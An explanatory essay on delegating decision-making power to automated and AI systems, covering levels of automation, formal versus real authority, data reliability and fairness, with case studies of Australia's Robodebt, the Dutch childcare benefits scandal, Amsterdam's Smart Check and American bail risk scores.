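# Delegating decisions to AI systems: when reliable and fairly used information justifies giving a system decision-making power

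## What it means to give a system decision-making power

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that a person would otherwise make, such as whether a family keeps a benefit, whether a bank makes a loan, which applicants get an interview, or when a car brakes. Some of this software follows fixed rules. Some of it is artificial intelligence (AI) in the current sense, a model that has learned patterns from many past cases and applies them to new ones. Governments, courts, hospitals and companies use both kinds, mostly because software processes many files quickly and cheaply, and sometimes because it makes fewer mistakes than their staff.

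*Decision authority* is the power to settle a matter so that the result takes effect unless someone steps in. *Delegation* means giving that authority, in whole or in part, to a person or system that acts on one's behalf. An organisation that delegates to software gives up some control in return for whatever improvement it gets, and weighing the two is difficult.

### Four arrangements

A bank can use a system in four ways when loan applications come in. The system can inform the loan officer by showing her an applicant's repayment history and leaving the rest to her. It can recommend a refusal, which takes effect only if she agrees. It can decide subject to review, so that the refusal goes out and an officer looks at it again if the applicant objects. Or it can decide and act alone, so that the refusal goes out and is final.

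Engineers have long used finer scales. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, writing about remotely operated undersea vehicles, listed ten levels of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places today's levels for driverless cars and AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using software tools) in the same tradition. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints the ten levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and then acts. Decision authority passes to the computer at level 6, because its choice takes effect even if the supervisor is at lunch.

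The same software can be used in any of these positions. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives automated lending decisions and fraud detection as examples of systems that normally run without human intervention. It adds that a fraud detector counts as having a human involved only as long as somebody can override it afterwards, that is, decide against its output. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose how much an agent does without its user, and that this choice is separate from how capable the agent is. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, so good performance does not by itself give a system authority. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) similarly notes that a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make.

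Shneiderman objects to a single scale because it suggests that more automation always means less human control. He points to surgical robots, which are highly automated and let a surgeon cut more precisely than an unaided hand could. His objection holds for tools that carry out a person's choice, but it is weaker where the software makes the choice. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) clarifies the difference by separating four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. The surgical robot automates execution, while a lending system automates the choice, so people lose some control over lending unless somebody designs a way for them to intervene.

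Organisations do not always know whether a system is supporting their decisions or making them. During 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, contacted 37 employers that it thought likely to be using automated recruitment tools. Most considered it unlikely that they were making solely automated decisions, but the ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment* concludes that 16 of the 37 probably were. Because of how the ICO selected these employers, and because taking part was voluntary, this proportion is not an estimate for employers in general. It does show how easily a product designed to support decisions can end up making them.

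### Formal and real authority

How can a system decide when a person signs? The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), gave an answer before anyone was asking it about AI. *Formal authority* is the right to decide. *Real authority* is effective control over what the decision turns out to be. Their model has a principal (a boss) and an agent (a subordinate) who must pick one project from several that look identical until somebody investigates. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and the agent does so with probability $e$. Each can raise the chance by working harder, at a cost. An informed principal picks the project she likes best. An uninformed principal with an informed agent does better to approve whatever he proposes, because a blind choice of her own could be much worse. Her expected payoff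 when she keeps the right to decide is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $B$ is the value of her preferred project, $\alpha$ (above 0 and at most 1) is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and $g_P(E)$ is what her own investigation costs her. The middle term is the rubber stamp.

Suppose the principal is a caseworker who has time to examine one file in ten, and the agent is a system that has a proposal ready for 95% of files. The system's proposal then settles $0.9 \times 0.95$, or about 86%, of the cases, though she signs all of them. In the model, she should approve an unexamined proposal whenever $\alpha$ is above zero, so even a mediocre system gains real authority if the person is busy enough. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority, and a large backlog is a common reason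 for buying the software.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output with less scrutiny than it deserves, is a further problem. Unlike the busy caseworker, who has too little time, a biased one would approve the bad proposal even with time to catch it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) gives a usable test of whether approval is more than a formality: the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it. The later discussion of legal rights to a human decision covers how well human review works in practice.

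Passing that test is not enough if the system has already chosen the options. A manager who picks freely from a shortlist of five, drawn by software from 500 applicants, has formal authority over all 500 but no influence over the 495 the software left out. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, narrowing the selection to a few is only level 3. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even when managers keep the sign-off, and that some of this authority belongs to the company that sold the system. He tested language models on 20 business decisions with two options each, and compared one model before and after its vendor's alignment training, the stage that tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. After the training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when it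 had a legitimate reason to. The tests establish that such limits exist, and a customer cannot remove them by writing better instructions. Because the tests used written scenarios, they do not establish how often a real firm runs into these limits.

In the 1997 theory, giving a subordinate the final say makes him work harder, since nobody will overrule him. This part of the theory applies poorly to software, which needs no such encouragement, though the people around it might. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) reports a model in which a firm may keep decisions away from a better-performing AI, because delegating them would weaken its employees' incentive to invest in their own judgement.

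### Reliable information

Information is reliable for a decision if it is accurate, current, relevant to that decision, and a valid measure of what it stands for. American records law has similar criteria. The US National Archives' rule *Who will make sure that my record is accurate* requires any record the agency uses to make a determination about someone to be accurate, relevant, timely and complete, as far as is reasonably possible "to ensure fairness to you". The rule doesn't list validity, which is easy to overlook because an invalid measure can consist entirely of true facts.

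Data can be plainly wrong. In October 2024 the UK Home Office introduced a border information system called Helios. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system as they came up. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Home Office Reprimanded After GDPR Failure at the Border*, staff using Helios had to get the owner of the source data to correct it, but had no working way to ask. They were also told to leave personal details out of their reports, which made it nearly impossible to identify the wrong record. Border officers stopped people for extra checks because of these records. A temporary reporting system was introduced a year later, and by the following March officers had reported 6,500 incidents, which led to around 5,000 incorrect records being removed.

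Data can also become outdated. In August 2025 HMRC, the UK tax authority, began fully rolling out a scheme that matched Child Benefit claims against airline data to find claimants who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki*, relaying reports in The Guardian, describes a parent who went abroad to collect a husband's remains and lost the benefit because nobody had updated the record to show the return.

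The same newspaper describes another parent who lost the benefit over a flight the family never took, because the child had an epileptic seizure at check-in. This is a problem of validity, since even a genuine booking is a poor measure of whether somebody has left the country, let alone stayed away for three months. These anecdotes are second-hand, but the UK's public spending auditor has reported on the scale of the problem. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* found that HMRC had suspended payments to an initial 23,794 claimants by October, and that more than 8,000 eligible people had lost their payments without warning. The pilot had included an early check against payroll records, which would show if a supposed emigrant still had a job in Britain. HMRC dropped that check for the rollout and restored it after the complaints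 began.

Relevance and accuracy are separate requirements. If a lender's model took account of the typeface in an applicant's covering letter, the record could be accurate, current and a good measure of the typeface, but it would have nothing to do with whether she can repay. Information can also be relevant without being shown to be accurate. The US Department of Justice's *Agency Requirements* cites a 1983 ruling in which a court held that a record of an unsubstantiated allegation against a federal agent was "relevant and necessary", although nobody had shown the allegation to be true.

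If the typefaces in the example turned out to predict repayment, people would still disagree about whether they were relevant, and better data could not settle the disagreement. Some would say that whatever improves the prediction is relevant by definition. Others would say that a fact about someone is relevant only if it bears on what she has done or is able to do, and that a coincidence in past data, however stable, is no reason to refuse her a loan.

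### Fairness and neutrality

A decision-maker is *neutral* if it decides only on relevant considerations, and irrelevant traits, the way a case is presented, and the interests of whoever runs the system make no difference. *Fairness*, in plain words, means that a process treats like cases alike and does not load its mistakes or burdens onto some people without good reason. (Researchers have several competing formulas for this, which come up with the bail decisions.)

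Neutrality and fairness often go together, but a rule can have one without the other. A rule that suspends a benefit when a return flight is missing from the record is neutral because it doesn't use names or nationalities. It is arguably unfair, though, because families with relatives abroad presumably fly more often and so would wrongly lose the benefit more often, through no fault of their own. By contrast, some employers promise an interview to every disabled applicant who meets the minimum requirements for a job. This promise is not neutral, because it depends on a trait that may have no bearing on the work, but many people think it is fair because it makes up for disadvantages elsewhere.

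Consistency is a weaker property than either of them. Software that applies a bad rule identically to everybody is perfectly consistent.

Neutrality towards the operator's interests is the hardest part to check from outside. Park had models rank the parties affected by a business decision and found that alignment training had shifted the models' priorities in particular directions, sometimes reversing their original order, rather than evening them out. A firm that buys such a system also gets the vendor's priorities.

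### The human baseline, and what control is for

A system should be compared with the *human baseline*, which is how well the people who would otherwise decide perform on the same cases. An agency that refuses to delegate still relies on staff who are sometimes wrong, hurried or prejudiced. If they get 6% of cases wrong and a system gets 4% wrong, an agency that insists on a flawless system will keep the higher error rate. The cases must be the same because a system that receives the easy files will look better than staff who receive the hard ones. The type of error also matters. A *false positive* is acting against someone, or treating someone, when it was not warranted, and a *false negative* is failing to act when it was. A system may make fewer errors in total but more of the worse kind.

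The baseline includes whatever people have built around the original decision-makers. Before Helios, a team repaired records in real time, and a comparison of two databases would have left that team out.

So control has a value that the error rate of a first decision does not measure. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes meaningful control as understanding, the ability to intervene, and responsibility that can be traced to somebody. In practice, these let an organisation correct mistakes it has noticed, and let the person affected contest mistakes it has not noticed, provided she knows there is something to contest. None of the travellers stopped at the border complained, and the ICO thought this might be because nobody had told them why they were stopped. Control also keeps someone answerable and makes it possible to withdraw the system, as long as there are still people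 who can do the work. Google withdrew Flu Trends, a tool for predicting outbreaks from web searches, whose early success did not last once search habits and the search engine had changed.

This doesn't mean that a person should approve every decision. Liu and Xu would grade authority by risk, giving AI full autonomy in routine tasks and only a supporting role in high-risk ones, but that seems too simple. Airbags are very high-risk, yet Shneiderman uses them as an example of a system that has to act alone because there is no time to ask. People exercise control over airbags earlier, when they design and test them. The value of human control depends on the stakes, how much time there is, whether the result can be undone, and whether the human would do better.

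### When the better decision-maker gives the worse result

A system that makes fewer errors than staff can still leave more wrong decisions in place if fewer of its errors are corrected. In an invented example, an agency has 10,000 cases a year, of which its staff would decide 600 wrongly and a system 400. Appeals correct 60% of the staff's errors, because claimants get a letter with reasons and an official who can reopen the file, but only 10% of the system's. That leaves 240 wrong decisions a year with staff and 360 with the system.

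| | Staff decide | System decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first decisions | 600 | 400 |
| Share that appeals correct | 60% | 10% |
| Errors corrected | 360 | 40 |
| Errors that remain | 240 | 360 |

The system makes a third fewer errors than the staff, but the appeals process around it leaves 50% more errors uncorrected. In general, if a decision-maker makes $n$ errors and appeals correct a share $c$ of them, $n(1-c)$ remain. Appeals would have to correct 40% of the system's errors for it to leave as few uncorrected as the staff. If appeals still corrected only 10%, the system could make at most 266 errors and leave fewer uncorrected than the staff.

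The rate might fall so far because claimants don't know that a system made the decision, or what data it used. The official hearing the appeal may also see the same faulty record that led to the system's error, or may trust the output too much. None of these problems is inevitable. With the old 60% rate, the system would leave only 160 errors, fewer than any other option in the example, so it may well be sensible to repair the appeals process and keep the system.

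The arithmetic is deliberately crude. It counts all errors as equally bad and leaves out the possibility that an appeal turns a right decision into a wrong one. It also counts a corrected error as no error, even though a family may have gone two months without a benefit before the correction. When HMRC relaunched its scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending anything. Appeals also mostly catch decisions that give people too little, since few people complain that they have received too much.

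Any actual case of delegation therefore raises five questions. What did the system decide, and how much formal and real authority did it have? What information did it use, and was that information reliable? How fairly did it use that information? How much better did it do than the people who would otherwise have decided? And what means remained to correct the system, contest its decisions, hold someone responsible for them, or switch it off?

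## Automated welfare debts and fraud checks in Australia and the Netherlands

In 2015 the Australian government began using a computer system to find people who might have been overpaid welfare benefits and demand the money back. Australians came to call the scheme Robodebt. It was simple automation, with no machine learning, and anyone could do the central calculation by hand. LSJ's *AI doesn't make decisions* corrects the popular belief that the scheme used AI. The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, described the system as "extremely rigid" in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The system applied the rules programmers had coded until a person changed them.

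### How averaging produced false debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, while employers reported each worker's pay for the whole financial year to the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Human Services spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the recipient had reported for each fortnight she was on benefit. It then asked her to explain any difference, and demanded repayment if she failed to show that she had reported correctly.

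Suppose that a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These rules are invented.) A woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year. She truthfully reports no earnings and receives A$600 each time. Averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Earnings of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by

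$$0.5 \times (1000 - 100) = 450$$

dollars, so the system concludes that she received A$450 too much 13 times over. The false debt is A$5,850. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to A$6,435.

Her tax record is accurate, but it isn't a valid measure of her fortnightly income, because an annual total shows what a person earned in a particular fortnight only if they earned the same amount all year. If her employer had recorded that she worked from July to December, and the department had averaged over those months alone, she would have had no false debt. The department often did average over the employment period that the employer had given. But according to the extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, that period might not match the time the person had actually worked.

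The scheme was consistent because it applied the same formula to everybody, but it was unfair because the errors fell on people with irregular incomes, who are also the people most likely to need a benefit for part of the year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who analysed departmental data for the Royal Commission, gives as examples people without standard full-time hours and especially students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017, and recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

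According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officials seldom used averaging before 2015. When they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement, and they also relied on other evidence that the person's income was regular. If a recipient confirmed that she had earned the same wage all year, officials had good reason to trust the average. Under Robodebt, they used averaging without this confirmation.

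### What the scheme replaced

Before Robodebt, Human Services staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year in which tax and benefit records disagreed. They read each file, spoke to the recipient, and could use legal powers to get information from the employer. Robodebt covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and later budgets added more years. Human Services expected to save around A$1 billion. Those savings depended on moving nearly all of the work online and removing staff from it.

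The estimate assumed that the recoverable money in the unreviewed files was proportional to their number. But a discrepancy between two records is not necessarily an overpayment, and the Royal Commission thought that staff had probably already found most of the overpayments in the 20,000 files they reviewed for each year. The scheme would therefore use a cruder method than the staff's on files that contained fewer real debts.

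In 2014, before the scheme started, Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated manually and found that just over 95% differed. That figure does not measure the size of the differences, some of which may have been small. The Royal Commission concluded from the results of a later pilot that, at full scale, about 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. Senior managers went ahead after the pilot and measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. A false debt improved both measures until somebody overturned it.

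### Making recipients disprove the debt

The *burden of proof* is the duty to establish a disputed fact. An agency that claims someone owes it money ordinarily has to show that the debt exists. Under Robodebt, the department gave recipients an income figure for a past period, and they had to disprove it or accept a debt. The periods went back as far as five years, and nobody had told recipients at the time that they would need to keep their payslips.

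This arrangement gave the system a great deal of decision authority. Robodebt worked much like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. But only welfare recipients routinely had a chance to stop it, and they had fewer records than the department and no power to demand them from an employer.

The department took a failure to reply as grounds for using the average, but this is weak evidence of a debt. Suppose the department sends notices to 1,000 people, 300 of whom were overpaid, and 40% of both the overpaid and the rest never reply. Of the 400 who don't reply, 280 (70%) owe nothing. That is the same proportion as among all 1,000, so the lack of a reply provides no information about whether someone owes money. It would be evidence of a debt only if people who owed money were less likely to reply than people who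 didn't. People who owe nothing may fail to reply for many reasons, such as having moved, fallen ill, or worked for a firm that has since closed.

Officials said they used averaging only as a last resort, when a recipient had not taken the opportunity to provide better information. This defence has some merit, because an agency that gave up whenever somebody ignored a letter would encourage people to ignore letters. But when recipients didn't reply, Human Services could have asked their employers, as its staff had done for years, or sent the cases to an officer. Neither would have been possible at the planned cost, so much of the expected saving came from reversing the burden of proof.

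Human involvement did not always help those who did respond. In January 2017 an employee told a journalist about several faults besides averaging. The system sometimes counted the same income twice because it had misidentified the employer, and it sometimes included income that the law exempts. According to a summary of the employee's allegations, officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that a recipient or employer had already provided, which would have left them very little authority over the outcome. The minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a response within 15 minutes of hearing about the allegations, and it did not address the incorrect debts. The department publicly dismissed the claims but introduced a manual check.

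Debt recovery was also fast and largely automatic. People still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began withholding part of their payments. Former recipients could have their tax refunds seized, and the system generated most of the seizure notices without human involvement. The department could also ask for an order forbidding a debtor to leave Australia. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after the scheme raised alleged debts against them. Those deaths may have led to reviews of individual files, but they led neither responsible department to review the scheme.

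### What officials knew, and what they told others

Robodebt was unlawful as well as inaccurate, because the Social Security Act bases entitlement on fortnightly income. Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy and legislation, advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. Staff at Human Services replied that one section of the Act allowed averaging, but that section allowed it only in specified circumstances.

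In January 2015 Social Services strongly advised against the proposal. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, then rewrote a briefing so that it no longer mentioned averaging or the need to change the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March did not explicitly mention averaging either, and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed". The committee approved it, so ministers who had not helped develop the proposal gave decision-making power to a system without knowing what it would do.

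In early 2017, after loud public criticism, Human Services paused the scheme to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Officials at Social Services concealed critical information from his office and falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet their earlier concerns. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed. Human Services also paid the consultancy PwC for a review but never took delivery of the critical report PwC had prepared. The scheme continued until shortly after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.

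The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported on them in March 2026. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister at the time of the proposal, and Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services, although the Royal Commission had made findings against both. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence for a criminal case.

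On paper, Robodebt had several layers of human control, including two departments' lawyers, a Cabinet committee, an independent Ombudsman and a tribunal. The Royal Commission recommended setting up a system to identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues, and publishing important first-instance rulings. Without those measures, a recipient could win her own appeal while the scheme kept applying the same rule to everyone else.

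### The bill, and Australia's rules since

The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the scheme's cost to the government at A$565.195 million. Other counts of victims are higher. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, two former officials, give 433,000 in a 2026 opinion article against delegating government services to AI, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000. These counts may be consistent, since a person could receive a debt notice and never pay any of it, but only the 381,000 figure clearly counts people who got money back.

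Australia has changed its rules unevenly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit the systems that make them. Under the framework, people would have a clear path to review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems worked, and independent experts could examine the algorithms. The government accepted 56 recommendations from the Commission at least in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Commission's recommendations on preparing budget proposals and cooperating with the Ombudsman are now in force, and the anti-corruption commissioners thought these should be enough to prevent a repeat of the misconduct they had found.

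Australia still lacks the legal framework. Public consultation closed in January 2025, and Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from late 2026, says the government had not yet given a date for a draft. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when an automated system had made a decision, explain the grounds, and guarantee a right to review. The bill had not passed. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney thinks the reforms so far have better protected individual rights but done little about the deeper structural causes.

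The Australian government uses an Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much home care an older person gets. In its 2026 report *Computer Says No*, the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research body, found that the tool frequently underestimates people's needs and that the assessors who meet them are not allowed to correct a wrong result. The Human Services employee alleged something similar in 2017, but about a system that claimed money back from people instead of giving them too little help.

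### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal is harder to attribute because it did involve a learned model, but much of the harm had other causes. Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the final amount afterwards, so families may have to return some of it. For years the authority applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document €500 of her own share of the costs might have to return all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

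A *risk classification model* helped decide whom to check by scoring applications. A civil servant then carried out additional checks on those with high scores. Amnesty International examined the model in 2021 and reported that one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that the civil servant was not told why a score was high. Without that explanation, an official cannot tell whether a score reflects a missing receipt or the applicant's nationality, and may easily begin the check assuming that something is wrong.

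The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face supervisory action as parents of Dutch descent, with a wider gap for some forms of enforcement (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). This gap does not by itself prove that the selection was unfair, since groups can differ in how often their applications contain errors. But nationality has no bearing on whether a parent paid her childminder, so a model that uses it is not neutral. Removing nationality from the inputs might not have closed the gap, because descent is different from nationality and may correlate with other facts in a file.

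Officials also used nationality outside the model. The tax office admitted that it had singled out some 11,000 families for scrutiny because they were dual nationals, according to DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021). By then, the data protection authority had found the use of nationality illegal. Renske Leijten, a Socialist member of parliament who pressed for a full inquiry, complained that parliament still had not been able to see what part nationality played in risk profiling.

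How much of the damage was the model's? A rough way to separate the causes is to write a family's expected loss as

$$H = s \times w \times L$$

where $s$ is the chance that the authority selects the family for a check, $w$ is the chance that the check wrongly goes against it, and $L$ is what the family then has to repay. The model affected $s$. Officials affected $w$, and sometimes $s$ as well when they picked families themselves. The law and the courts set $L$. If the model doubled $s$ for a family of foreign descent, it doubled the expected loss. In the example above, the all-or-nothing rule raised $L$ from €500 to €10,000, which multiplied the loss by 20. The numbers are only illustrative, and the factors were not independent, since a high score may have made officials more suspicious. Still, the same model under a proportionate law would have caused far less harm, and the same law without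 the model would have gone on ruining families whom officials selected in other ways.

The two parliamentary inquiries also examined much more than the software. A committee of the Dutch House of Representatives took evidence under oath and published *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), its report on what had happened, in December. The government resigned the following month. A second committee then investigated how it could have happened and published *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), or "blind to people and the law". According to BTW Media's summary, the second inquiry found that politicians had pressed for tougher enforcement, the laws had left agencies little room for judgement, officials had treated signals as grounds for suspicion, and courts had upheld the harsh results.

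The Dutch system selected applications for checks, but officials made the accusations and also picked out families by other means. Popular accounts often reduce this to a story about an algorithm. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, for example, write that in 2021 a self-learning system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of fraud. The government resigned in 2021, but the families were wronged years earlier, and not all 35,000 cases can be attributed to the model. The same article mentions more than 2,000 children taken into state care. NL Times' *Dutch child benefits scandal led to thousands of forced family separations* reports that a later inquiry led by Mariëtte Hamer found at least 3,532 children had been separated from their families. That figure covers families whose finances collapsed in the scandal as a whole, so it does not measure the model's effect either.

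Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also argue that AI systems reverse the burden of proof. In both countries, however, people chose where that burden fell. Dutch law required parents to document their costs, and Australian officials decided what would happen when a recipient didn't answer. The software made it easy to demand proof from very many people at once, which is a good reason to decide who has to prove what before automating.

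In October 2019 the Dutch Council of State allowed the tax authority to reduce an allowance in proportion to the missing costs, and in 2020 parliament added a hardship clause to the law. Both changes lower $L$. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require systems it classes as high-risk to be registered, but this requirement had not taken effect by autumn 2026. The Netherlands already has a public register of government algorithms, and one entry describes Amsterdam's attempt to do better.

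### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began work in 2021 on Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. According to the Dutch newspaper Trouw, city officials set out to avoid repeating the childcare scandal. Trouw investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and they published their findings in 2025. The city had been unusually open with them, answering a public records request with several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants.

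Smart Check had much less authority than Robodebt. Amsterdam's staff already screened applications for mistakes and passed worrying ones to an investigator. The model was meant to replicate this first screening, and an investigator would still look into any application it flagged. The model was trained on historical data and used 15 data points.

It was of a type called an *explainable boosting machine*. In its basic form such a model works out a separate contribution for each input and adds them up:

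$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{15}$ are the facts about the application, each $f$ is a curve learned from past cases, and $\beta_0$ is a starting value. Because the contributions add up, an official can see which facts raised a score and by how much. The Dutch civil servants who checked childcare claims did not have this information.

The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a critical blog post, describes the 15 criteria as non-sensitive. Even without sensitive traits, an early version of the model was biased against migrants and men when the city tested it. The developers responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

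In one common method of reweighting, developers weight the files in the training data so that each group has the same rate of referral to an investigator. For example, if staff referred 300 of 1,000 files from migrants and 200 of 1,000 files from other applicants, the weights would bring both groups to the overall rate of 25%.

| | Files | Sent to an investigator | Weight of those files | Weight of the rest |
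|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants | 1,000 | 300 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Others | 1,000 | 200 | 1.25 | 0.94 |

The 300 files now count as 250, and so do the 200, so the model learns from data in which both groups attract suspicion equally often. If the original difference came from staff prejudice, this correction removes it. But if part of the difference was justified, or if new applicants don't resemble the old ones, the correction can go too far and the model will flag too many people from the second group.

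Before the pilot ended, the City of Amsterdam claimed in its register entry that the corrected model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, country of birth and nationality. It also claimed that the model was better than a staff member at judging which applications deserved investigation. The city said it would decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for its residents.

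Smart Check then processed live applications, and neither claim held up. The model was still not fair and effective, according to the Pulitzer Center's presentation of MIT Technology Review's story. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The Digital Speaker adds that the model now also unfairly flagged Dutch nationals, so the bias had partly changed direction. Overcorrection of the kind described above could produce this reversal, as could chance, since a pilot contains far fewer cases from each group than the historical data. The city scrapped the system.

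The officials behind Amsterdam's project believed they could prevent fraud while protecting citizens' rights, and they spent a great deal of time and money following recommended practice. The Digital Speaker concludes that the project proved algorithms "can discriminate faster, and with greater confidence". That seems unfair, because the model never decided an application by itself and the city withdrew it after a trial. Robodebt's managers also ran a pilot, but they expanded the scheme despite alarming results. Amsterdam had said in advance that its pilot would determine whether the project continued, and it acted on the results.

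The city's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, opposed Smart Check while it was still in development. Even if Smart Check had succeeded, one could object that a city should not single out people who ask for help as possible cheats, however evenly it spreads the suspicion. No pilot could answer that objection, because it concerns the purpose of the screening. The journalists asked whether a risk model can ever really be fair. The answer depends partly on which measure of fairness one chooses, since several reasonable measures conflict, as the American bail cases show.

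Abandoning the model did not make Amsterdam's screening fair. Staff went back to screening applications, and before the pilot the city had found that their decisions were less equal than the model's on almost every sensitive characteristic.

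## Risk scores and judges in American bail hearings

Bail is the release of a defendant before trial. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home on a promise to return or must first deposit money. The legal purpose of bail is to protect the public from further crime and to bring the defendant back to court. Judges may not use it as a punishment, because no court has yet convicted the defendant.

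*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A defendant can lose his job after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. But a defendant whom the judge releases may commit a crime against someone else.

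A bail decision depends on a forecast of what the defendant will do. Courts have used risk scores to help make that forecast for decades, with Kentucky beginning in 1976.

### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool used in several states. *PSA Factors and Pretrial Outcomes*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the project that promotes the tool, lists its nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest, earlier convictions for misdemeanours, for felonies and for violent crimes, court dates missed in the past two years, court dates missed before then, and any earlier sentence to incarceration.

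Each factor carries points, and the points produce three results. According to *Pretrial Readiness*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the defendant gets a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. A separate formula then turns these results into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) explains that this formula also accounts for local matters such as a jurisdiction's resources. The recommendation therefore combines the scores, which are forecasts, with a policy choice about how much risk justifies bail.

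The judge keeps the formal authority to decide. The PSA's rules make its output fairly easy to check. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate scores by hand, because people make arithmetic mistakes, and requires every report to show all nine factors and all three results. If a report counts somebody else's conviction, a defence lawyer who notices can point it out.

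The inputs are mostly facts from court records and do not include race or gender. The weakest part of the information is the outcome the scores predict, a new arrest. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because police miss many offenders and watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group will have longer records and appear to reoffend more, so the forecasts will look accurate when researchers check them against later arrests.

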